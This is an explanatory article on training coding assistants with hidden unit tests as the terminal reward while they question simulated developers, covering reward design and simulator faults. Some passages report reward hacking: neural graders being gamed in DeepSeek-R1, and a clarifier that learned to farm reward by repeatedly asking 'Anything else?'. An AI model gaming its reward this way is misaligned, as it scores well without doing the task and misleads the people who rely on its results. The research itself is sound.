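# Unit tests as the final reward for training coding assistants in conversation with simulated developers

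## The training setup and the terms it uses

Coding assistants are language models that write programs on request. Requests tend to be incomplete, and an assistant that never asks questions has to guess the missing details. One way to train it to ask is to have it practise with a simulated developer, a second language model that plays the person who wants the code, knows the details missing from the opening request, and answers questions about them. The assistant then submits a program, and the only reward is the result of running unit tests on it. Questions are not graded separately, so they affect the reward only through the code that the assistant writes afterward.

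### One conversation

A developer who runs a web shop asks for a Python function `shipping_cost(basket, country)`. The basket is a list of prices in euros, and the developer supplies each country's rate as a percentage of the basket's value. Four things that matter to this (invented) developer are missing from the request:

| Hidden requirement | What the developer wants | Chance that an unasked guess is right | Hidden tests |
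|---|---|---|---|
| Free-shipping threshold | free from 50 euros | 0.2 | 4 |
| Rounding rule | up to the next cent | 0.5 | 3 |
| Unknown country | raise an error | 0.6 | 2 |
| Empty basket | return 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Thresholds differ a lot between shops, so a guess at one is usually wrong, but almost any programmer would return 0 for an empty basket. If the assistant asks about one of the four, it learns that one for certain.

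A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers have written them since at least the 1960s. Two of the ten tests for `shipping_cost` might look like this:

```python
def test_threshold_france():
    assert shipping_cost([49.99], "FR") > 0
    assert shipping_cost([50.00], "FR") == 0

def test_empty_basket():
    assert shipping_cost([], "FR") == 0
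```

Any threshold other than 50 euros fails the first test, and three more tests repeat the check for other countries. Each of the ten tests depends on only one requirement, so a wrong threshold fails those four and doesn't affect the other six. The tests are hidden, meaning the assistant never sees them, even after it writes the code.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Two standard terms apply here as *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines them. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. Here the policy is the assistant, which assigns probabilities to possible next messages given the conversation so far. A rollout is the full record of one episode, which here is one conversation from the request to the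 scored code. The reward is terminal, meaning it arrives once, at the end of the conversation.

Suppose that in one rollout the assistant writes the function straight away, wrongly sets the free-shipping threshold at 100 euros, and guesses the other three requirements correctly. Six tests pass and four fail. Under an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if every hidden test passes and 0 otherwise, this rollout scores 0. In a second rollout the assistant asks about the threshold and about unknown countries, guesses the rest correctly, and scores 1. Training then makes the messages of the second rollout more probable and those of the first less probable. Because the score doesn't identify which messages raised it, training reinforces the two lucky guesses in the second rollout as much as the two questions.

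If the assistant asks no questions and its four guesses are independent, the function passes every test with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.054. The probability rises to 1 if the assistant gets all four answers and makes no programming mistakes.

### The formal definition

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, write this kind of conversation as a finite-horizon partially observable Markov decision process, which is the textbook model for acting step by step without seeing everything that matters:

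$$\mathcal{M} = \{\mathcal{O}, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mu_1, \mathcal{R}, N\}$$

In the shipping example the symbols stand for the following.

- $\mu_1$ is the distribution that tasks come from. Each draw supplies a visible opening request $o_1 \in \mathcal{O}$ and hidden information $c \in \mathcal{C}$, such as the reference solution, the code that defines what the developer wants. The hidden part stays fixed for the whole episode, so the developer cannot have a change of heart about the 50 euros halfway through.
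- $a_t \in \mathcal{A}$ is the assistant's message at turn $t$, either a question or the final code.
- $o_t$ is everything the assistant can see at turn $t$: the request plus all questions and answers so far.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the transition, which appends the latest message and the developer's reply to the history.
- $N$ is the turn limit. The episode ends when the assistant submits its code or runs out of turns.
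- $\mathcal{R}$ holds the rewards $r(o_t, a_t, c)$.

The general definition allows a reward at every turn. With a terminal all-or-nothing reward it reduces to

$$r(o_t, a_t, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the final code and passes every hidden test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r(o_t, a_t, c)\right].$$

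Since the sum can only be 0 or 1, $J(\pi)$ is simply the probability that a conversation ends in code that passes.

The setup is "partially observable" because the assistant can learn about $c$ only from the developer's replies. Suppose two developers send exactly the same request, but one has a threshold of 50 euros in mind and the other 100. The assistant sees the same $o_1$ in both cases, so its first message has the same probabilities. If that message is finished code, it can satisfy at most one of them. Greater programming skill would not help, because the 0.2 in the table is due to missing information.

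*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) gives a matching definition for requests. It compares the set $H$ of all programs that meet the stated requirements with the smaller set $H^*$ of programs that the user would accept. A problem is incomplete when an unstated requirement excludes some programs in $H$ from $H^*$. For `shipping_cost`, $H$ contains a program for every possible threshold, and $H^*$ contains only programs that use 50 euros. A useful answer removes programs from $H$ that the developer would reject.

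### Why the tests can do the grading

Every rollout needs a score, and large-scale training produces too many for human graders to keep up with. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to give coding agents isolated environments (sandboxes) to work in. Over two weeks, it created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. Code can be scored automatically because a computer can run it and check the output. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual reward signal for code comes from running it against unit tests.

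Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers and sorted their rewards into checks by tools such as compilers and tests, similarity to a reference answer, and scores from a learned model. They recommend execution as the main reward for code generation wherever it is available. In the shipping example, a similarity score would mark down a correct function for using a different loop from the one in the reference solution, and a learned grader could be wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the company used predefined test cases for code problems. It avoided neural graders on reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, they proved open to reward hacking, where the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task.

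Rewarding only the final test result also means that nobody has to define a good question for the conversation. By contrast, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, reward an assistant's questions directly, for seeking information that matters and for being answerable by the user. They first had to measure which kinds of missing information are associated with failure across 700 incomplete software issues, and then what separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A final test reward also prevents some exploits, such as asking a great many questions to collect a reward for each. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on agents that edit web interfaces, uses a single terminal reward for a similar reason, describing it as the hardest kind to exploit.

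A test suite runs the code on only a small sample of its possible inputs, and Ma and colleagues point out that a program can pass and still be wrong on the rest. Training nevertheless treats any program that passes the ten tests as what the developer wanted.

### Two neighbouring kinds of training

In much of the training for code generation, the model reads a complete problem description and learns to produce a program. In the notation above, $o_1$ already contains everything in $c$ that affects the tests, so no question can raise the reward and the best policy is to start writing code at once. Wu and colleagues argue that models trained only on such material learn to produce code even when the request is unclear or incomplete. To address this, they had Google's Gemini model rewrite programming problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, had it write suitable clarifying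 questions, and trained models to imitate those questions. The share of responses that asked a question rose by as much as 40 percentage points. In this method the examples determine in advance when to ask a question and what to ask, whereas with a test reward both depend on the outcome of the conversation.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar setup that also ends in hidden tests, but the feedback between attempts comes from public tests. Models trained on competitive programming problems saw the public test results after each attempt and could revise their code. Once the code passed the public tests, or after the third attempt, it was tested on the full set, including private tests. The model received a reward of 1 for passing everything and −1 for any failure, with a small penalty for invalid code along the way. The share of test problems that Llama 3.1 70B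 solved within three attempts rose from 27.5% to 40.1%. Keeping the private tests hidden mattered because a model that sees expected outputs can copy them into its next answer.

Agents that work on whole repositories follow the same pattern, running commands, editing files and reading the output over many turns. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, lists test logs among what such an agent sees, but the agent's reward is still a single pass or fail at the end. Yan and colleagues report that the trainer in the Amazon system takes the agent's finished changes to a separate sandbox and runs the tests there.

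In that setting, a log line for `shipping_cost` showing that shipping on a 50-euro basket should have cost 0 but came out at 4.00 would reveal much of the free-shipping rule. An agent that can read that line has little reason to ask the developer, so training will teach it to submit early and then fix its code. The assistant in the shipping conversation sees no test output, so it can learn about the four requirements only by asking.

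### Where the setup came from

In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier system that picked its clarifying questions from a prepared dataset before coding. Their own method produced new questions by prompting a model, without training it. The model wrote several programs for the same request, and the researchers ran them on the same generated inputs. If the outputs differed, the request was probably ambiguous, and the model compared the conflicting programs to generate its questions. Given the shipping request, one program might charge for a 75-euro basket and another might not, which would prompt a question about the threshold. The method would probably miss the ambiguity about an empty basket, since nearly all the programs would return 0 whether or not the developer wanted that.

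The method flagged 140 of the 427 short Python problems in a benchmark as ambiguous. GPT-4's rate of correct first attempts rose from 70.96% to 80.80% when humans answered its questions, and to 78.69% when a simulated user did. Both the humans and the simulated user read the correct test cases before answering, so part of both gains may come from test content that the answers revealed to the model.

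In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) studied what models do without such a procedure. They manually rewrote the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, to produce 762 ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete variants. The prompt let the models either write code or ask questions. More than 60% of the responses were still code, and for most models the rate of correct first attempts fell by 35% to 52%.

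The rewriting was difficult because deleting a word often did not hide the requirement. A sorting problem without the word "descendingly", for example, still showed the order in its worked examples. Wu and Fard therefore added wrong alternatives to make the problems ambiguous. Anyone who builds such training tasks faces the same difficulty, because the rest of the request can reveal a deleted requirement.

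Researchers next trained models through simulated conversations. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a simulated user on tasks that included ambiguous database requests, and checked whether the final query returned the right result. Labels in their data still determined whether each turn called for a question or an answer. In February 2025, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues) scored whole simulated conversations, but its reward combined task success with a length penalty and a rating from a language model. A month later, Zhou and colleagues used tests alone as the reward for the programming half of their benchmark, ColBench. Each function had ten hidden tests, and the model received a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. Before any such training, GPT-4o solved 16.2% of the programming tasks when it had to write the function immediately and 40.4% when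 it could talk to the simulated developer first.

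## How the task and the simulated developer are built

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to write the 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks in the programming half of ColBench. Another model plays the developer in each conversation. Errors at either stage are hard to notice, because a wrong test or a wrong answer from the developer lowers the score just as bad code does.

### Writing a task from scratch

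To create each ColBench task, a model reads an excerpt of web text and writes a Python function of up to 50 lines, a vague description of that function, and ten unit tests. The pipeline then runs the tests on the function and keeps the task only if the function passes.

The assistant starts with only the description. The simulated developer also has the function, which serves as the reference solution, and answers questions about it in words but writes no code. The conversation lasts at most ten rounds of messages, and then the ten tests score the assistant's submission. *InfoPO* (2026), a later training method, uses the same round limit and number of tests.

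If `shipping_cost` were a ColBench task, its reference solution might look like this:

```python
import math

RATES = {"FR": 8, "DE": 6}   # percent of the basket's value

def shipping_cost(basket, country):
    if country not in RATES:
        raise ValueError("unknown country")
    total = sum(basket)
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return math.ceil(total * RATES[country]) / 100
```

Three of the four hidden requirements are easy to find here: the threshold, the error for unknown countries, and the rounding (`math.ceil` rounds up). The fourth, the empty basket, has no line of its own. A developer model has to trace the code to see that the prices add up to 0 and the last line therefore returns 0. The code also includes behavior that nobody asked for, since an empty basket sent to an unknown country raises an error because the country check comes first.

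Running the function on its own tests removes functions that crash and tests with a wrong expected value. If a test expects shipping on a 20-euro basket to France to cost 2.00 but the function returns 1.60, the test fails and the pipeline drops the task. The filter runs only the reference solution, so it shows that this program passes the tests but gives no evidence that any other program would fail them.

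Suppose the model had written all its threshold tests with baskets of 20 and 80 euros. The reference solution passes them, and so does a function with a threshold of 30, 60 or 75 euros. An assistant that never asks about the threshold could easily get full marks on this task. To catch the problem, the pipeline would also have to run wrong programs, such as the reference solution with its threshold changed from 50 to 60, and check that they fail.

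The filter also doesn't check the description. If shipping is free "above 50 euros" in the description but the code uses `>=`, the code and the tests still agree, so the task passes even though there are two defensible answers for a basket of exactly 50 euros. A task also passes if its description accidentally states every requirement, which leaves the assistant nothing to ask about. Most ColBench descriptions probably do leave something out, since GPT-4o solved more than twice as many tasks when it could talk to the developer, but that average doesn't show whether any particular description does.

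### Deleting details from a complete request

The alternative is to remove details from a complete request. Two projects did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python repositories, each with unit tests for checking a fix. The people who assembled the set had already removed issues that were underspecified or had invalid tests, so the full text of an issue should normally be enough to solve it.

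*Ambig-SWE* (2025) pairs each full issue with an underspecified version. Vijayvargiya and colleagues controlled more closely which information was removed. They had GPT-5 label the categories of information in each issue and then write three new versions, each without a randomly chosen subset of those categories. This produced 1,500 incomplete issues. The researchers checked 50 by hand to see whether the intended details were gone, the other details remained, and the result still read like a plausible issue. This sample is small enough that even if all 50 passed, around 6% of the full set, or some 90 issues, could still be faulty.

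When researchers delete information from an issue, they know what is missing. They can give an agent both the full and shortened versions and measure how the missing information affects its performance. *Ambig-SWE* uses shortened issues because an issue that was vague to begin with has no complete version to compare against. However, the generated versions are less realistic. Naturally vague issues contained more code snippets and error messages, more information on how to reproduce the problem, more links, and more half-finished sentences. An assistant trained on generated issues might therefore learn to ask for things that real developers usually include.

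The two methods also differ in how well the request, the answers and the tests fit together. In ColBench, any question about what the function does has an answer in the reference solution, and the filter has already confirmed that this solution agrees with the tests. But ColBench doesn't list the requirements that the description leaves out, so it's unclear which questions could affect the score.

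Deletion does provide such a list, but the tests existed before anyone chose which details to delete, and some deletions don't affect them. For example, asking for a deleted software version gains nothing if the bug occurs in every version. But if the rewrite drops the exact wording of an error message that a test checks, the assistant can hardly pass without asking. The deleted detail may also still be visible in the repository, much as the examples in Wu and Fard's sorting problem still showed the sort order. And the tests may check something that is missing even from the full issue, and then a developer who knows only the issue can't help.

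Removing the simulated developer is one way to test whether a set of tasks rewards conversation. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work from a dialogue, replaced every user reply after the opening request with a notice that the user was not available. Performance dropped significantly across models. If performance had not dropped, the request and the repository would have given the agents enough information, and training on those tasks would not teach them to ask questions.

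### The developer's effect on the reward

The simulated developer doesn't grade anything, but its replies help determine the grade. In the notation of the formal definition, the replies are part of the transition $\mathcal{T}$. Writing $u$ for the model and prompt that produce them, the quantity that training maximises is really

$$J_u(\pi) = \Pr(\text{the final code passes every hidden test} \mid \pi, u).$$

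The same assistant $\pi$ can have a high $J_u$ with one developer and a low one with another, on identical tasks and tests. The best policy can also change with the developer. For example, if a developer states every requirement in its first reply, whatever the assistant asked, the reward doesn't train the assistant to choose the right question.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, measured how large this effect can get. They kept the ColBench tasks, the tests and the facts known to the developer, and changed only the instructions describing the developer's manner. A search procedure repeatedly rewrote those instructions to find versions that made the assistant fail, and other models screened out conversations in which the developer had broken the task. On 50 new tasks, the share of tests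 that GPT-5.4 passed fell from 44.6% to 27.2%, and the share of tasks it solved completely in all three attempts fell from 14% to 2%.

The effect varied by assistant. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 27.8 points in a separate search run against it, while MiniMax-M3 lost only 3.8, which is within the margin of error. Because the search was designed to find difficult developers, these numbers are closer to a worst case than to the normal variation between people.

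The choice of model also matters. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 business tasks and swapped the model that played the user. The mean reward changed by 15.2 points. The tasks came from the τ-bench family, where an agent serves a customer and uses software tools, so the figure may not carry over to programming. For ColBench, Zhou and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the simulated developer, and they warn in their instructions that results may differ with the 8B version.

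### What the developer knows and what it volunteers

The ColBench prompt, which Xie and colleagues reproduce, tells the developer model to answer only from the hidden information, to say it doesn't know if the answer isn't there, and to keep each reply to two sentences. Each rule is meant to prevent a different failure, but none is guaranteed to work.

The two-sentence limit makes it harder for the simulated developer to give away the whole solution at once, but can't prevent it for a short function. For example, the answer "Charge the country's percentage, rounded up to the cent, but nothing from 50 euros. Raise an error for unknown countries" has two sentences and no code, yet it reveals everything in `shipping_cost` that an assistant would be likely to get wrong. An assistant that had asked only about rounding would then pass the tests without having thought of the threshold.

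*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), which trains assistants in conversation on mathematics, coding and writing, gives the simulated user in coding tasks a full description of the required behaviour instead of a reference solution. The user answers the assistant's questions but never pastes the description or writes code. Because the user model has no reference code, it can't copy any and doesn't have to trace a program to find an answer. But a description in words may leave out cases that a program covers. For example, if it lists only the four requirements of `shipping_cost`, it doesn't specify clearly what should happen when an empty basket is sent to an unknown country, while the reference solution does.

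The simulated user can also leak the tests if it has read them, as it had in the ClarifyGPT experiments. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, prevents this by hiding the checks from the simulated user. It also forbids the user to introduce new names, code or numbers, and has it decline if the agent asks it to write code or do other parts of the agent's own work.

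A tighter approach is to write the answers in advance. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which covers everyday assistant tasks, the simulator needs enough information to be realistic, but the task becomes trivial if it reveals the wrong thing. For tasks where the agent should take the initiative, *VitaBench 2.0* therefore fixes beforehand what extra information the simulated user can give on request. This works for facts the task's makers expected someone to ask about, but it is less suited to programming, where an assistant can reasonably ask about any input the function might receive.

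Language models also tend to help more than the prompt asks for. Jain and Sandhu found that the most common fault in their simulated users was giving information before the agent requested it. This had little effect on the reward, but successful agents made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average when it happened. In 24.4% of successful episodes, the user had broken its instructions in some way. Volunteered information is a problem for training with hidden tests, because the conversation ends in a reward of 1 whether the assistant asked for the threshold or the developer gave it unprompted.

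*SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions with a simulated user, cites recent studies warning that such users can be overly cooperative and inflate an agent's success. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions of real developers and tests them by comparing each simulated reply with the real user's reply at the same point. It also replays each session with two agents, one that repeats the actions the real user objected to and one that avoids them. If the simulator is faithful, the second agent should get better results, because the user has less to correct.

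### Answers that the tests contradict

A developer model can also invent requirements. Suppose the assistant asks how `shipping_cost` should treat an unknown country and gets the reply that it should charge a flat 15 euros. That is a sensible policy, but the reference solution raises an error, and two hidden tests check for that error. An assistant that follows the reply scores 0, while one that ignores it and guesses correctly can score 1. After enough conversations like this, training leads the assistant to rely on its own guesses over the developer's answers.

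Even a fairly low error rate in the simulated developer's answers can make some questions useless. Suppose the developer model answers each question wrongly with probability $e$, and a wrong answer always leads to wrong code. Asking about a requirement then gives correct code with probability $1 - e$, so it helps only if $1 - e$ is higher than the chance of guessing right. With $e = 0.1$, asking about the threshold raises the chance of getting it right from 0.2 to 0.9. Asking about the empty basket gains nothing, because a guess is also right 90% of the time. An assistant that asks about all four requirements passes only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the time.

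ColBench's instruction that the developer model admit ignorance is meant for questions that the hidden information doesn't answer. But the reference solution determines what happens for every input, so when the developer model says it doesn't know how the function behaves, it has usually failed to work out what the code does. The assistant then has to guess, and the tests may still check the detail. Admitting ignorance does less damage than a false answer, since it at least shows the assistant that the detail is unresolved.

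How common such errors are depends heavily on the simulator. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a customer-service benchmark whose simulated users have assigned personality traits, and found errors serious enough to affect the task in 244 of them (28%). *Dialogue SWE-Bench* reports that, in 120 sampled dialogues, its own simulated user scored at least 97.5% for staying faithful to the issue and for not pretending to have abilities such as running code. The two checks used different tasks and criteria, so they aren't directly comparable, but the results vary too much to assume that a new simulator is reliable without checking it.

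### A developer who answered vague questions

The clearest case of an over-helpful simulator spoiling training comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. Their setting was customer service in retail and air travel (again τ-bench), and the reward didn't come from tests. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to put questions to the customer on behalf of a separate agent. It earned a reward for each question according to how much the answer helped a model predict the customer's true goal:

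$$R = \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x)$$

Here $G^*$ is the text of the goal, $L$ is its length in tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes), $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ is the question and $A$ is the answer. $R$ is positive if the answer makes the true goal more predictable, and zero if the clarifier asks nothing.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking for the payment method brought out the gift card number and earned a reward of 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange brought out nothing new and earned −0.05. So the reward seems to favour questions that bring out missing facts, as intended.

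In preliminary experiments, the clarifier learned to ask repeatedly whether the customer had any more information. The simulated customer had instructions to reveal its goal gradually, and it answered each vague question by revealing the next part. Every repetition earned a reward, so the clarifier never had to work out what was missing.

Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter customer prompt, under which the customer gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions. It answers questions like "Anything else?" with "No, that's all." They then tested the clarifier with the original, more forthcoming customer. The agent's success rate was 17.8% with the trained clarifier and 15.4% without one, and the clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 before training. The paper gives no success rate for a clarifier trained with the forthcoming customer,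 so it's unclear how much of the gain is due to the stricter prompt.

The same thing would probably happen if hidden tests were the only reward, though Deng and colleagues didn't try it. If the simulated developer reveals one requirement of `shipping_cost` each time the assistant asks "Is there anything else?", then after four repetitions the assistant has all four requirements and can pass every test, just as if it had asked four specific questions. ColBench allows ten rounds, which is more than enough for this. A terminal reward is the same for both approaches, but the vague question is easier to learn because it works on every task.

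With a real developer, a vague question like "Is there anything else?" would often fail. People leave out the empty basket because they haven't thought about it, and the question won't necessarily make them think of it. But some real developers would answer an open question with exactly the missing detail, and an assistant trained only with a simulated developer given the strict prompt never learns this.

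### Checking the simulator

Reading finished conversations, as in the two audits above, shows how often a simulator goes wrong, and the same kind of check can be used to discard bad scores. *RealCLI* (2026), which evaluates agents that work with people at the command line, has a judge assess the simulated user separately from the agent, including whether its answers were faithful and whether it leaked information. If the simulator's own record lists information as disclosed but that information never appeared in the message, the judge treats it as not released. When a simulator failure directly caused a low score, the judge marks the score as contaminated. Marking scores this way would also be useful in training, where an assistant otherwise gets a 0 for following a false answer.

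*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) turns existing tasks, such as those in SWE-bench, into conversations and checks the simulated user's messages before the coding agent receives them. The simulated user has the full issue and the reference solution, and at each turn it also receives the agent's reply and code changes. It plays one of three roles: an Expert Nitpicker who makes precise corrections, a Vague Requester who leaves most decisions to the agent, or a Mind Changer who changes course partway through.

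A second model, the conversation validator, then works as follows.

1. Before the conversation starts, the simulated user splits the issue into subtasks. The validator checks that they cover every necessary step, include nothing irrelevant, and come in a sensible order.
2. At every turn, the validator checks that the user's next message fits the issue, the subtasks and the assigned role, and that the agent can understand it and act on it.
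3. If a subtask list or a message fails, the validator returns it with the reasons, and the simulated user tries again. The agent receives only messages that have passed.

At the end, the benchmark's original tests decide whether the agent succeeded, since the simulated user's approval isn't enough. In one published conversation, the Vague Requester ended by telling the agent that the result looked fine. The agent had fixed the intended bug, but its rewrite had broken 10 of 13 tests that used to pass.

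The validator's criteria would catch a message that strays from the issue, such as a request for an unwanted feature, but they don't cover messages that give away the solution. In another conversation about the same bug, the Expert Nitpicker dictated the exact assignment statement for the agent to add, and the validator accepted the message. That may be acceptable in a benchmark meant to imitate a fussy reviewer, but in training it would reward the assistant for code that the simulated developer wrote.

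The Mind Changer role is supposed to reverse the overall goal during the conversation, but the tests still check the original goal. In the published example, the user changed only the method of fixing the bug, so the tests remained valid. If the user had changed what the code should do, an agent that followed the new instructions would have failed the tests.

Brehme and colleagues have so far run a pilot on 11 tasks. The agent solved 4 with the Expert Nitpicker, 4 with the Mind Changer and 3 with the Vague Requester, compared with 3 when it received the full issue. Those differences are too small to mean much. The pilot had no run without the validator, so it isn't known how many bad messages the validator stops or how many good ones it rejects.

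For small functions, a stricter check may be possible, because a checker can run the reference solution. If the simulated developer says that shipping is free from 60 euros, the checker could run `shipping_cost([55], "FR")`, get 0, and send the answer back for correction. That would catch many invented answers, but it wouldn't stop the simulated developer from giving correct information that the assistant didn't ask for.

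## What a final test score pays the assistant for asking

If the simulated developer answers every question correctly but volunteers no information, the assistant's gain from asking depends on how the training setup combines ten test results into one number.

### Two ways to score the same code

Let $K$ be the number of hidden tests, and let $s_k(y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it fails. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compare two rewards, which in this notation are

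$$R_{\text{all}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_k(y) = 1 \text{ for every } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{frac}}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

$R_{\text{all}}$ is the all-or-nothing reward, and $R_{\text{frac}}$ is the fractional reward, the share of hidden tests that pass. A `shipping_cost` function whose only mistake is the threshold scores 0 under $R_{\text{all}}$ and 0.6 under $R_{\text{frac}}$.

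Both all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards are in current use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, trains its coding agent with an all-or-nothing reward and gives no reward for intermediate steps. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains several models to work as a team, sets the team's reward to the share of tests its program passes.

The *SWEET-RL* paper defines the ColBench reward as all-or-nothing, but some secondary accounts describe it as a fraction. The confusion may come from Zhou and colleagues' public evaluation script, which prints both the success rate and the percentage of tests passed. The script also builds the pairs of better and worse conversations used in training, and the accompanying instructions don't specify which score ranks them, so the paper's definition is the one to go by.

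The choice may matter less on ColBench than the shipping example suggests. After training with *InfoPO*, Qwen2.5-7B passed 53.4% of the hidden tests and fully solved 42.6% of the tasks, so on the tasks it didn't fully solve, it passed only about 19% of the tests on average. In the shipping example, by contrast, an assistant that guesses all four requirements and gets at least one wrong still passes 41% on average. A mistake on ColBench apparently tends to break most of the tests at once, as a wrong return format would, which brings the fractional reward close to 0 as well.

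### The value of a question

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the best expected result after hearing the answer, minus the best expected result available now. With the test reward $R$ as the result, this is

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h, a}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[R(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[R(y) \mid h]$$

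where $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the question, $o$ is the answer and $y$ is the program that the assistant submits. In the first term the assistant chooses its program after hearing the answer, so it can write a different program for each possible answer. In the second it has to commit to one program now. If no answer would change the code, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing.

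If the assistant asks nothing, its expected all-or-nothing reward for `shipping_cost` is 0.054, the chance that all four guesses are right. Asking about the threshold raises the chance of getting it right from 0.2 to 1, so the chance of overall success rises to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, a gain of 0.216. Asking about rounding instead would gain only 0.054, because the guessed threshold would still be wrong four times out of five. But if the assistant already knows the threshold, the rounding question gains 0.27, five times as much.

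A question adds more to the chance of success when the assistant already knows the answers to others, because each answer multiplies that chance. An answer about rounding doubles it, which adds more when the chance is 0.27 than when it is 0.054. Asking about unknown countries adds 0.036 if the assistant asks nothing else and 0.36 if it already knows the threshold and the rounding rule.

The fractional reward adds up instead. Without questions, the assistant can expect

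$$0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.44$$

where each term is a requirement's share of the tests times the chance of guessing it right. Asking about the threshold gains 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The other three questions gain 0.15 for rounding, 0.08 for unknown countries and 0.01 for the empty basket. These gains are the same in any order, since no test depends on more than one requirement. If every test depended on all four, a single wrong guess would fail the whole suite, and the two rewards would be identical.

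Under the fractional reward, the value of a question also depends on how many tests cover it. If the suite had one threshold test and six rounding tests, the threshold question would gain 0.08 and the rounding question 0.30, so an assistant allowed only one question should ask about rounding. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the threshold question would still come first, because failing one test is as bad as failing several. When a model writes ten tests for a function, the number covering each behavior probably isn't meant to show how much that behavior matters to the developer, but the fractional reward treats it that way.

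In both cases, the four gains add up to the final expected reward minus the starting one. For the all-or-nothing reward, 0.216 + 0.27 + 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.946, which is the final 1 minus the starting 0.054. M R and colleagues use this to justify training on the final result alone. The assistant can't change the expected reward before any question, so a policy that maximises the final reward also maximises the total value of its questions, provided it makes good use of the answers.

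Their experiments are on image generation, where the assistant asks about details missing from the description of a picture. The only reward was the share of these hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description. When the assistant asked exactly one question per hidden detail, that share rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. When it could ask nothing, the share was 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions, not to guess better.

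### Which reward trains better

The fractional reward is useful early in training, when perhaps none of the conversations about a task ends in code that passes every test. An all-or-nothing reward would then score them all 0 and give the assistant nothing to learn from, while the fractional reward still scores a program that passes six tests above one that passes two.

Li and colleagues tested whether the fractional reward helps in the end. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems, once with the fractional reward and once with the all-or-nothing reward, with all other settings the same. In their main comparison, the model learned faster at first with the fractional reward, but the advantage disappeared. By the end, its first attempt was correct 40.9% of the time with the fractional reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. With 16 attempts per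 problem, it solved 55.6% with the fractional reward and 57.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. Another model, Qwen3-4B, was correct on 44.2% of first attempts with the fractional reward and 46.4% with the all-or-nothing reward. Giving harder tests more weight didn't reliably help, nor did starting with the fractional reward and switching to all-or-nothing a third of the way through.

Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. In one problem, the program had to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by the number at each position. It passed 84% of the tests, but it relied on enormous integers and ran out of time on the rest. Another attempt was close to the correct method but failed every test because of one logical error.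 A reward based on the share of tests passed favours the first attempt, although the second is the better starting point. Li and colleagues looked at 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 attempts was fully correct, and had a language model label the failures. In 57.4% of those problems, training would have reinforced an attempt with the wrong approach while discouraging one that needed only a small fix.

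*CodeLift* (2026) reports a similar result for agents working on whole repositories. Training with the raw share of tests passed as the reward collapsed quickly, and variants of that reward did no better than the all-or-nothing reward.

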